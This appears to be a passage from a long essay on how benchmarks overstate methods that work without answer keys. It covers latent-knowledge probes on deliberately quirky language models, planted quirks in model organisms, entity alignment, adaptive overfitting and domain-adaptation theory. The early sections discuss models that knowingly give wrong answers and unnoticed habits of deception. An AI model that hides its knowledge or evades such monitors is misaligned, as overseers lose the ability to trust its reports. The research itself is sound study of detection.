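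The team listed two important differences between their test and the situation they care about, both of which make the test easier. First, a future model may be very good at imitating human mistakes, because its training text is full of them, whereas there was little reason for GPT-4 to represent the mistakes of a small model. Second, GPT-4 had probably read many examples of people doing the test tasks correctly. Nobody has written down knowledge that goes beyond what people know, so it may be harder to draw out of a model.

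Mallen and colleagues' quirky models deal with the first difference fairly well, because the researchers taught each model the overseer's mistakes. They wrote twelve sets of yes-or-no questions and trained eight language models on each set separately, which gave 96 quirky models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic error when it contains "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, a model trained on addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78, and a model trained on geography says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

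The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal states. In the main test, they trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested it on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check answers to easy questions and hopes to catch false answers to hard ones.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. The share of the truth signal that a probe recovers is

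(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor comes from a probe that learned Bob's answers and the ceiling from one that learned the correct answers with Alice in the prompt. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, which is about three-quarters of the way up. Without the step from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

So the networks still represented the right answer while giving Bob's wrong one, and a probe trained without any examples of Bob could find it. This is evidence against a simulator that repeats what a mistaken overseer believes, but it does not rule out a probe that tracks what a well-informed person would say. Such a probe would also get a perfect score, because the researchers could look up or calculate every correct answer. The operator of the vault had the same problem.

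A related tool flags suspicious cases without trying to correct them. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' typical readings on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new readings differed from them. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The tool did less well on the question sets where the two characters' answers hardly differed, so it can't have been responding only to an unfamiliar name.

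The researchers acknowledge that none of their models could produce answers that people would find hard to evaluate, and that other work had found that different measures of a question's difficulty barely agree with one another. They also acknowledge that teaching a network two characters probably overwrote some of its natural workings, and that a network that has to imitate thousands of people is unlikely to keep each one's beliefs readable at all times. They didn't test a model such as the human simulator, which relies throughout on something that isn't the truth but matches it wherever people can check.

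### Probes that learn without labels

All the probes so far learned from labelled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had proposed a probe that doesn't need them, called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, the researchers feed the network two versions, one that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no". If the probe gives these the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, training minimises the average of

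(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from giving a probability of one half every time. Computing their sum requires no answer key. On ten sets of questions, the resulting probes were right 71% of the time on average, compared with 67% for asking the models directly.

Properties other than truth can also achieve a perfect score. Suppose each prompt mentions a professor who favours one of the answers. The professor agrees with exactly one version of every question, so a probe for the professor's opinion also scores zero, the best possible value. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can find a feature of this kind.

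A probe that calls every true statement false and every false one true also scores zero, so someone has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues suggested testing sentences of the form "X and not X", which must be false. A user could do this without a key. Mallen and colleagues instead reversed any probe that scored below 0.5 on labelled examples. The reversal matters because Roger had found that some probes with random weights look quite accurate after that step alone.

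The table gives the share of the truth signal recovered by the best labelled probe, by CCS, and by a similar unlabelled method that takes the direction in which the two versions of a question differ most.

| Probe | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | Trained on everyone's questions, tested on Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best labelled probe | 89% | 75% | – |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
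| Direction of greatest difference | 66% | 54% | 36% |

These methods were invented to learn from unlabelled data. The last column shows their results when used as intended, with all the available data and no labels except to fix the sign. They did far worse this way than when the researchers restricted them to Alice's easy questions, so their ability to learn from unlabelled data hurt their performance.

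They were also sensitive to wording. On one model, Mistral 7B, the share for CCS fell from 67% to about zero when the questions came in many formats, but recovered to 52% when each ended with the same standard question. The best labelled probe hardly changed (87% and 83%) when the formats varied, but fell to 65% with the standard ending.

For unlabelled probes, accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to accuracy on Bob's hard ones. This was less true of labelled probes. A developer could therefore estimate an unlabelled probe's accuracy on hard questions by measuring it on easy ones. But nobody has shown that the relationship holds for networks whose errors arose in some other way.

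### Three conveniences of standard data sets

In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual data sets make these methods look better than they are. In most of these data sets, no other feature stands out more than truth does, true and false statements are about equally common, and the model can give a definite answer to every question. Real tasks may have none of these properties. The researchers altered data sets to remove each property in turn, then tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from labels on much easier questions. No method was reliable on any of the three kinds of altered data.

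For the first kind, they took school maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a distraction to one solution at random. When the distraction was a statement in the prompt that a professor agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

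In another test, politicians' statements had two labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers agreed better with leaning than with accuracy. When it asked about accuracy, this was still true of every method except certain combinations of many probes. When the researchers asked which online comments were sexually explicit, the answers from all but one of the methods matched general toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

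Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature the model represents most prominently. That fits the results, but they infer prominence only from which feature the methods find, so a user with a new task couldn't check beforehand whether that feature would be truth.

The second kind of data had unequal numbers of true and false examples. Some of it was sequences of computer commands, most of them harmless and a few designed to install malicious software. People looking for rare attacks will usually have data like this. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75.

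The best result came from a probe trained not on those examples but only on labelled comparisons of which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, which is evidence that something like truth can carry over between very different tasks. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the same method scored only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data. On maths solutions, two methods that use no labels did significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but as well as usual or better when every one was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

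The command data also contain an accidental clue. According to the paper's appendix, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A rule that only recognised the weaker model's work would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79. There is no sign that any method used this clue, and it can't fully explain a score of 0.87. But like varsortability in the causal simulations, it is an unplanned pattern, and it occurs in a data set built specifically to give less inflated scores.

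For the third kind, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this by

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G stands for the scores on maths and X for the scores on an equal mixture of both. The value is close to 1 if the opinions all get nearly the same middling score, and 0.5 if the method treats the two kinds of statement identically. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none reached a relative confidence of 0.6. If the average scores are equal, 0.6 means that the scores for opinions vary two-thirds as much as those for maths. Someone reading the output would see confident verdicts on questions that have no answer.

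The researchers hoped that combining many unlabelled probes, or adding labelled easy questions to the unlabelled training, would solve these problems. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably. They did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and they concede that a mixture of school maths and political opinions is not very realistic.

Even these scores were obtained with help from the key. The researchers decided which end of an unlabelled probe's scale meant "true" by choosing the direction with the higher AUROC, which requires the true labels. They also read the network at the layer where CCS had worked best on the unaltered maths problems. Both choices favour the methods, so they make the failures more convincing but would have been a reason to doubt a success.

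Canavan and colleagues are especially worried about failures that go unnoticed. Someone might use an unlabelled method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could score the method on those cases, so it might keep missing them until something went badly wrong. They extend the warning to their own data sets, because a method that copes with all three difficulties could still fail because of a fourth that nobody has thought of. Finding out which difficulties a real task contains may require knowing some of its answers, a problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle.

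### Marks left by planting

The correct answers are known for quirky models because researchers trained the errors into them. Many other tests also train a model to hold a false belief or have an odd habit, then check whether a method for examining networks can identify it. If the training itself leaves detectable traces, these tests will be too easy.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow training leaves strong marks on a model's internal states. They examined 33 models that they or others had trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. An automated investigator that saw how each model's internal states had changed could identify the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best investigator that could only chat with the models did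 so for 39%. The marks were visible even when the model was processing unrelated text. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few marks or none, so a habit picked up that way would probably be much harder to find.

The researchers attribute this to the narrow training material. When every example concerns baking, the network can improve its predictions by always favouring baking. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the marks considerably. When the training material contained equal amounts of baking and unrelated text, the investigators on average no longer identified even the general subject, but some models also learned the planted facts less well.

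In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (July 2026) showed that this remedy is unreliable. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, because a stronger habit might be easier to detect. In eight comparisons using one way of reading the networks, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

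How a model acquired its quirk mattered much more. With the same reading method, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked it into one of the model's ordinary training stages instead of adding it at the end. The rate was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating the replies of another model that already had it. No other training method was consistently easy or hard to read across quirks and base models. A developer who tested a detection method on models trained in only one way could therefore badly misjudge how well it works.

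These results don't directly show that Mallen and colleagues' scores are too high, because the team used probes to find the truth behind an error, without comparing the network to an earlier version of itself. But Mallen and colleagues also planted errors through narrow training, and the training method made some difference. The best probe recovered 76% of the truth signal when they changed the model through a small set of added weights, and 69% when they retrained the whole model.

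The three quirks were harmless and the models had only about a billion parameters, so Szablewski and colleagues can't tell how easy it would be to find a habit of deception in a much larger system. Most of their strongest results also relied on comparing a model with an earlier version without the quirk. Someone who suspects that a model developed a bad habit during ordinary training may have no suitable earlier version to compare it with.

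## How these benchmarks favoured success, compared

The way researchers plant a quirk can make it easy to find, and each of the other tests was made easier in a similar way. Designers need a known answer to grade against, and how they get one limits which problems they can use.

| Case | How the designers knew the answer | Which problems that led them to use | What changed outside the benchmark | Can a user notice failure without the key? |
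|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated worlds | They described one body twice | Pairs with an exact map | Different bodies, or a new model with no reward in it | By watching the robot, but not from the training score |
| Words | Bilingual dictionaries existed | Well-documented languages with similar Wikipedias | Distant languages, other kinds of text, very little text | Sometimes: the shapes of the clouds give some warning, and a speaker can check a sample |
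| Lost scripts | Scholars could already read the script | Scripts with a known relative | Perhaps no relative, and few texts | Rarely: it takes a find like the tripod tablet |
| Neural networks | They ran both networks on matching items | Collections that come in pairs | Other subjects, and sets collected separately | Partly: maps fitted with other networks may disagree, but the alarm level came from the key |
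| Factors behind images | A program drew the images from chosen factors | Clean images with a few independent factors | Camera noise and correlated factors | Partly: disagreement between runs is a warning, but runs can agree and all be wrong |
| Causal graphs | A program drew the graph | Random graphs in which variance rises along the arrows | Other units and other kinds of graph | Partly: an answer that changes with the units can't be trusted |
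| Language models | People could answer the questions, or researchers had planted the errors | Questions with definite, checkable answers | Questions nobody can check, and errors nobody planted | Seldom: a consistent probe may be tracking a professor's opinion |

Anyone can run the check in the causal row by converting one variable to other units and running the method again. If an arrow reverses, at least one of the two graphs is wrong, but the graph may still be wrong if none does. The other partial checks can also expose some failures but can't confirm a success. The tripod tablet came close to confirming one, but researchers can't plan a discovery like that.

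For simulated worlds, images and causal graphs, the designers chose the answer and generated the problem from it. This can bias the benchmark through patterns they don't notice, such as variance that rises along the arrows of a causal graph. For words, scripts and most questions put to language models, somebody had to find the answer first, so the benchmarks tend to contain the easier problems.

### What the tested problems had in common

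**A correct answer exists.** A complete answer key guarantees this, so the advantage appears in all seven cases wherever researchers graded the answer itself. It is absent from tests that graded behaviour instead, such as the one with the cheetah and the walker, and from tests that deliberately included questions without answers, such as the political opinions that Canavan and colleagues mixed with school maths. Outside the benchmarks there may be no correct answer, but a method that always gives an answer will still give one. For example, Iberian may have no surviving relative, and a system with feedback loops has no causal graph of the kind these methods return.

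**People could find the answer.** Benchmarks favour success when they include only problems that people could solve. This effect is strongest for scripts, and an invented example shows how large it could be. Suppose there are 100 lost scripts, half of them easy and half hard, and scholars have read 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. A program that nobody has tuned to the test deciphers 90% of easy scripts and 10% of hard ones. It will get about 41 of the 50 scripts that scholars have read right, or 82%. The same program will get about 9 of the 50 unread scripts right, or 18%.

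Tests of word translation need a dictionary, and tests of language models need questions whose answers can be checked. These requirements similarly favour success. Benchmarks in which a generator supplies the answer avoid this effect, but researchers can reintroduce it, as Zhang and colleagues did by leaving out two simulated bodies on which even training with the correct pairs had worked poorly.

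**Both sides came from similar processes.** In one word-translation test, changing the algorithm that produced one language's vectors reduced precision from 82 to zero. The network tests often used two halves of one collection, and the single-cell tests measured the same cell twice. Deciphered scripts show the effect less clearly, because Gothic and Old English had diverged over centuries and the program did badly on that pair. Images and causal graphs have only one set of data, so there is no second side to compare.

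**In most of these keys, each item has exactly one partner.** This is true of the two pendulums, and disentanglement makes a similar assumption by requiring one number per factor. De Blanc's corridors are an exception because five squares had to fit onto four, and so is the Ugaritic test, because most words had no cognate in the other list. The issue doesn't arise with causal graphs, because the method is given at the start which measurements belong to which variable.

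### Entities without a partner

Database researchers have measured what happens when many items have no partner. A *knowledge graph* stores facts as labelled links between entities, such as a link from Thailand to Bangkok labelled "capital". *Entity alignment* is the task of finding which entries in two such graphs refer to the same thing, usually to merge the graphs. *A Benchmark and Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Graph Entity Alignment* (2021) criticises many of the usual test sets because almost every entity in them has exactly one counterpart. As an example of how real graphs differ, *Toward Practical Entity Alignment Method Design* (2023) gives football clubs, which appear in the general-purpose graph YAGO but not in a graph of political events.

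In *Knowing the No-match*, Sun, Chen and Hu (2021) built DBP2.0, a test set with many *dangling* entities, which have no counterpart in the other graph. They started with two graphs from DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia in several languages. Every entity in the two graphs had a match, and they deleted some entities from each to leave the partners dangling. They couldn't just use entries that lacked a link to the other language, because DBpedia's links are incomplete and an unlinked entry may still have a counterpart.

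The Chinese–English version has 84,996 Chinese entities, 118,996 English ones and 33,183 true pairs. A program that assigns a partner to every Chinese entity can match at most about 39% of them correctly, or about 28% if it assigns one to every English entity instead. The same program could have scored 100% on the older benchmarks.

Sun and colleagues' programs first discarded the entities that seemed to be dangling, then matched the rest. With the most successful detection method, 31% of the proposed matches were correct from Chinese to English and 24% from English to Chinese. Much of the difficulty was in the matching itself. The programs ignored names, and even when every tested entity had a partner, they ranked the right one first only 36% of the time. That figure was the same in both directions, so it doesn't explain why English to Chinese was worse. The researchers attribute the difference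 to dangling entities, which make up a larger share of the English graph and go undetected more often there.

The researchers helped these programs by giving them a sample of true pairs and a sample of entities known to be dangling. In *Lambda*, Yin, Xiang and colleagues (2024) did without the second sample and still did somewhat better in all six language directions, but their F1 scores were only 0.25 to 0.36. They also mention that dangling entities in DBP2.0 generally have fewer links than the others. Sun and colleagues had noticed this clue in an older test set and tried to keep it out of DBP2.0, so it may have survived there in a weaker form.

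This more realistic test also has a selection effect. The designers could be sure that an entity had no partner only by deleting the partner, so both encyclopaedias once covered every dangling entity. The test can't show whether an entity that only one of them has ever described, such as a village or a local politician, would be easier or harder to recognise as unmatched.

### Ambiguous cases

The remaining selection effect is that designers leave out problems with more than one plausible answer. De Blanc's corridor had sensors that distinguished its two ends, and the entity-alignment benchmarks had names that distinguished their entities. Jang, Kim and Ko (2026), in *HELEA*, found that 82% of true pairs in one standard test set and 99.9% in another had identical names. False candidates almost never shared the target's name, so a rule that looks only for identical names did very well.

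Jang and colleagues then added 15,000 pairs of namesakes to each set, such as *Romeo and Juliet* the play and *Romeo and Juliet* the ballet, and had the programs decide whether each pair was a true match. On the first set, the name rule was right 41% of the time, which is worse than answering "yes" to everything (50%). BERT-INT, a neural method that had ranked the right partner first 99.4% of the time on the standard version, judged about 63% of all pairs correctly, but only about a third of the namesakes. These figures exaggerate the problem, because half of the pairs in the new test are false matches chosen to be confusing, surely a much larger share than in an ordinary merger. But they show that the standard score gave almost no information about how a method handles namesakes.

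Several of the seven cases don't fit this pattern. The mirrored maze kept its symmetry, and either solution counted as a success. Images and causal graphs are ambiguous in theory, and the designers did nothing to remove the ambiguity, but the generators happened to leave clues that a method could use to choose between the candidates. Mallen and colleagues deliberately included questions that the imagined overseer would get wrong.

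### How the key gets through

Even when designers hide the key from a program, it can reach the people who build the program in three main ways.

One way a benchmark can favour success is by letting developers tune a method using the true pairs. In *FLORA*, Peng, Bonald and Suchanek (2025) present an alignment method that needs no known pairs, which they note are usually unavailable in practice. But they set two of its thresholds to the values that gave the highest F1 in their experiments, and calculating F1 requires the true pairs. This may have helped only a little, because another of the method's settings made little difference over a wide range. In *A Critical Assessment of State-of-the-Art in Entity Alignment*, Berrendorf, Wacker and Faerman (2020) suspect that researchers in this field commonly tune directly on the test set. Among the seven cases, ConsensusAlign's developers said that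 they tuned it on the pairs they used for scoring.

Researchers can also favour success by running a method from several random starting points, with the settings fixed, and reporting the best result. This can matter far more than tuning when few runs succeed, as with English and Finnish words. It matters less when a score that doesn't use the key can identify good runs, as agreement between runs did fairly well for disentanglement.

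The last of these doesn't require any individual researcher to look at the key. Researchers publish the methods that score well, and others build on them. Over the years the surviving methods come to suit the test, even if each team used it only once. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied the general problem, now called *adaptive overfitting*, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). A test set gives an unbiased estimate for a method chosen without reference to it, but that guarantee no longer holds once earlier scores have influenced the choice.

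### A thousand guessers

Suppose 1,000 people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each expects to get 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5. The expected top score is about 66, a little more than three standard deviations above average. The winner can still expect to get only 50 right on 100 new questions, but someone who sees only the winning score will think that the winner knows something.

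A longer test helps. With 10,000 questions, the best of the thousand would be expected to score only about 51.6%. For k methods that are fixed in advance and n independent questions, a standard bound limits the chance that any score is off by more than ε to

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

With 1,000 methods and 100 questions, this guarantees with 95% confidence only that no score is off by more than 23 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, the figure is 2.3 points.

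The bound fails when people use earlier scores to design new entries. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple way to exploit this. A contestant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that got at least half the questions right, and submits the majority answer to each question. With our thousand guessers, the sets kept would average about 54% correct, and by a rough calculation the majority vote would get about 96 of the 100 questions right. It would still get only about half of any new questions right, because the contestant has used the scores to reconstruct the key to the original questions.

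Under their remedy, the Ladder, the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This limits how many times a contestant can learn something new. The possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas under the usual rules an attack like this makes it grow with the square root. Dwork and colleagues also give a method for safely reusing a test set many times.

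Real contestants seem to do much less damage than this attack would. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The leading entries did slightly worse on the part of the test whose scores contestants could see during the contest than on the hidden part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One explanation Blum and Hardt suggest is that people who use the test only to check whether a new method clearly beats the last one are roughly following the Ladder without knowing it.

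### New test sets for old benchmarks

The best-known check on adaptive overfitting is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had by then competed for almost a decade on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could, including the instructions to labellers, and tested a wide range of existing models on them.

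Every model was less accurate on the new tests, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

Recht and colleagues divide such a fall into three parts: adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the populations that the old and new images represent, and chance in drawing the new set. Chance is too small to explain the fall, because a test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. If adaptation were the main cause, the later models, which had the most opportunity to adapt, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more, so the researchers conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected the easiest images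 from their pool, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

This counts against the idea that researchers mostly fool themselves by reusing a test set. It is less reassuring about whether accuracy carries over between benchmarks in the same family. A careful team tried to follow ImageNet's procedure but ended up with a slightly different population of images, and models lost accuracy on it equal to about five years of progress on ImageNet.

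Later work has extended the finding about rankings. *Position* (2025), otherwise critical of how people test AI, accepts that model rankings have held up under many kinds of change in the data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt describes ImageNot, a data set that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar data sets, so Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

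Hardt also thinks that this stability doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks to compare language models. Rankings of language models can mislead partly because some models have seen more material resembling the test than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this. Models ranked differently on two related sets of maths problems, but the rankings became much more consistent after each model had practised on the task.

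Stable rankings help someone choose a method for finding a mapping, but they don't show that the mapping is right, because the best of several methods can still fail on the target. The seven cases also give less reason than ImageNet does to expect stable rankings. In causal discovery, changing the units alone moved NOTEARS from excellent to poor, and switching from random graphs to chains reversed the order of FLOP and DirectLiNGAM. The ImageNot researchers could also train each design again with labels for the new images, whereas a target use has no such labels.

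### Fresh problems from the same recipe

A designer with a generator can avoid adaptive overfitting by drawing new problems for every test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that are enough to infer a method's average performance from its score. The test items must have played no part in building the method, they must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. New problems from a generator can meet all three conditions, but the inference covers only problems from that generator. Extending it to other problems, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call *extrapolation*, requires further assumptions.

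Suppose each of the 100 questions asks which of two variables causes the other, and the data come from the usual causal simulator. One more contestant joins the thousand guessers and always answers that the variable with lower variance causes the one with higher variance.

| Contestant | First test | Fresh test, same simulator | Fresh test, each variable in a random unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 guessers | About 66% | About 50% | About 50% |
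| Variance rule | About 93% | About 93% | Close to 50% |

The lucky guesser fails the fresh test, but the variance rule passes it and would pass a million more questions from the same simulator. The rule's high score accurately measures its performance on that family of questions.

Even when researchers test every new method on fresh problems, the methods they keep can become fitted to the generator that produces those problems, because methods that exploit it keep scoring best. Larger tests make this selection more accurate, since fewer methods survive by luck and more survive because they suit the generator. The habit of deleting arrows with weights below 0.3 could have lasted for this reason, no matter how many simulated graphs researchers tried.

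A method's success may depend on how the benchmark's data were produced. Varying that procedure can reveal the dependence, as standardising the data did in 2021, but somebody has to think of the right variation. Researchers had compared causal methods on newly generated graphs for several years before anyone published the effect of changing the units.

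## Arguments for and against relying on a benchmark score where no answer is known

Nobody can try every variation of a benchmark, so users have to rely on a limited set of tests to decide how far to trust a mapping. The simplest reason to trust it is statistical, since a method that often fails should have failed at least once in a long series of tests. This reasoning gives an exact figure, and users can apply it without understanding why the method works.

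### Counting successes

Suppose a method fails on a fraction q of problems, and a researcher tests it on n problems drawn independently. It passes all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So after 100 successes in a row, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, and after 300 that it is below 1%.

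ConsensusAlign had no failures in 105 cases on COCO, but those cases were not independent. Yin and colleagues fitted only five bridges, one per random seed, and each supplied the maps for all 21 pairs of networks, so a wrong bridge would have spoiled all 21. The results therefore don't justify the 2.8% limit on the failure rate that 105 independent cases would. All five bridges also came from the same collection of photographs and captions.

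| What counts as one trial | Trials | Failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map between two networks, on COCO | 105 | 0 | 2.8% |
| One fitted bridge, on COCO | 5 | 0 | 45% |
| One collection of data, COCO only | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| One collection of data, all seven that they fitted separately | 7 | 4 | 87% |

(The approximation 3/n is poor for so few trials, so the table uses exact values.)

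The second row applies to someone who plans to refit the bridge on COCO with a new seed, and the last row applies to someone with a new collection. The last row slightly overstates the risk, since two of its four failures probably came from a lack of data, which a user could notice without a key. One could also count networks as the trials. When Yin and colleagues attached four new vision set-ups to the finished bridges, three had errors between 0.009 and 0.037, but the fourth had an error of 0.181.

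Trials can also be partly independent. If results from the same bridge have a correlation of ρ, the 105 results are equivalent to about 105/(1 + 20ρ) independent ones. That is 105 when ρ is 0, about 10 when it is 0.5 and 5 when it is 1. A test without failures can't show how strongly failures cluster.

A method would have to succeed on 59 unrelated collections in a row before a user could be 95% confident that it fails on no more than 5% of new ones. The user's own collection would also have to be a random draw from the same population, which is unlikely given how researchers choose benchmarks.

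### What a higher score adds

A user can allow for this by splitting the chance of a correct mapping into two parts:

P(correct) = p·r + (1 − p)·s,

where p is the chance that the target resembles the benchmark family in the ways that made the family solvable, r is the method's success rate on that family, and s is its success rate on targets that don't resemble it.

| | p | r | s | P(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
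| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Better benchmark score | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.545 |
| Better reason to expect resemblance | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.695 |
| Method that copes better elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.625 |

Raising the score from 0.95 to 0.99 removes four-fifths of the errors on the benchmark but adds only 0.02 to the chance that the target mapping is correct. Even a perfect score would raise that chance only to 0.55.

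The comparison doesn't depend on the exact values of p and s, which are guesses. No experiment in the seven cases measured them, and s can be one half, as for a coin toss between two mirror-image mappings, or about zero, as for early word-translation methods on English and Finnish. Raising r improves the chance of a correct mapping only in proportion to p, while raising p improves it in proportion to r − s, which is large whenever a method works well on its benchmark and badly elsewhere. If p is 0.95 and r is 0.99, the chance of a correct mapping is about 0.95, and the score deserves nearly all the trust that people place in it.

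A check on the finished mapping can help more than a better score. Suppose a check passes 90% of correct mappings and 10% of wrong ones. A mapping that starts with a 0.545 chance of being correct and passes the check has a chance of

(0.545 × 0.9) / (0.545 × 0.9 + 0.455 × 0.1) ≈ 0.92.

But the rates of 90% and 10% would have to come from problems with a key, so the user again needs the target to resemble those problems. If the check passes wrong mappings as often as correct ones on the target, a mapping that passes still has a 0.545 chance of being correct.

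### Bounding the error on new data

Learning theorists have tried to replace the guess about resemblance with a measurement. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from labelled examples in one setting, the source, and then work in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from some people's email and then sorts a new user's. For any classifier h in a chosen class, they proved that

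ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ,

plus an allowance for estimating d from a limited sample. Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on the source and the target. The distance d is large if two classifiers in the class could disagree much more often in one setting than in the other. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

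A benchmark supplies the first term. A user can estimate the second without any target answers, by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples and seeing how well it does. But λ includes the error of h* on the target, which nobody can measure without target answers. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) makes the same point about a similar term in its own bound. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), later work found a way to estimate λ when some target answers are available.

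For spam, it's reasonable to assume that λ is small, because people mostly agree on what spam is. In general, the assumption can fail without warning. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with an example much like the following. A thousand points lie along a line, alternating between target and source, starting with a target point. The correct answer is "no" for all 500 source points and "yes" for all 500 target points. Each available classifier answers "yes" to the left of some cut-off and "no" to the right. A classifier with its cut-off at the far left is right about every source point but about at most one target point. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each set, so ½d is only 0.002. The bound still holds, because λ is 0.998, but a user without target answers would see only a perfect score and nearly identical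 data.

Real data rarely alternate like this. But the same paper proves that, without target answers, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed unless the two sets of data are similar and one classifier does well on both. Both requirements remain even if the same question always has the same answer in both settings.

The bound applies to mappings only when someone uses a fixed mapping on new data. Jha and colleagues did this when they trained a translator on Wikipedia passages and used it on medical records. Most of the methods in the seven cases search for a new mapping for each problem, so there is no fixed h. One could treat the whole method as h and each problem as one example, but then a benchmark on a single collection provides only one example.

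Even a few known answers for the target greatly reduce the need to rely on a benchmark score. If a Maithili speaker checked 60 randomly chosen entries in a word list and found no mistakes, the 3/n rule would put an upper limit of 5% on the list's error rate, regardless of how the researchers made the list or how it scored elsewhere. Nobody can do this check for a script that no one can read.

### The extrapolator's circle

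If users can't measure how well a mapping fits the target, they might argue from how the method works. Biologists reason similarly when they test a chemical on rats to learn whether it harms people. Rats are a good guide if the chemical acts the same way in both species, but a biologist who already knew how it acted in people wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle, and Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, credits it to Steel, Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks. Mappings have the same problem. The decipherment program's results on Gothic would be a good guide to Iberian if Iberian had an equally close relative among the languages tested, but scholars could confirm that only by reading Iberian.

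If we assume that a result carries over unless there is some reason to doubt it, we will extrapolate most easily to the targets we understand least, because the less we know about a target, the fewer differences we know of. Trott points this out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. For example, under this rule we would trust a program's reading of a script most when scholars knew almost nothing about the script.

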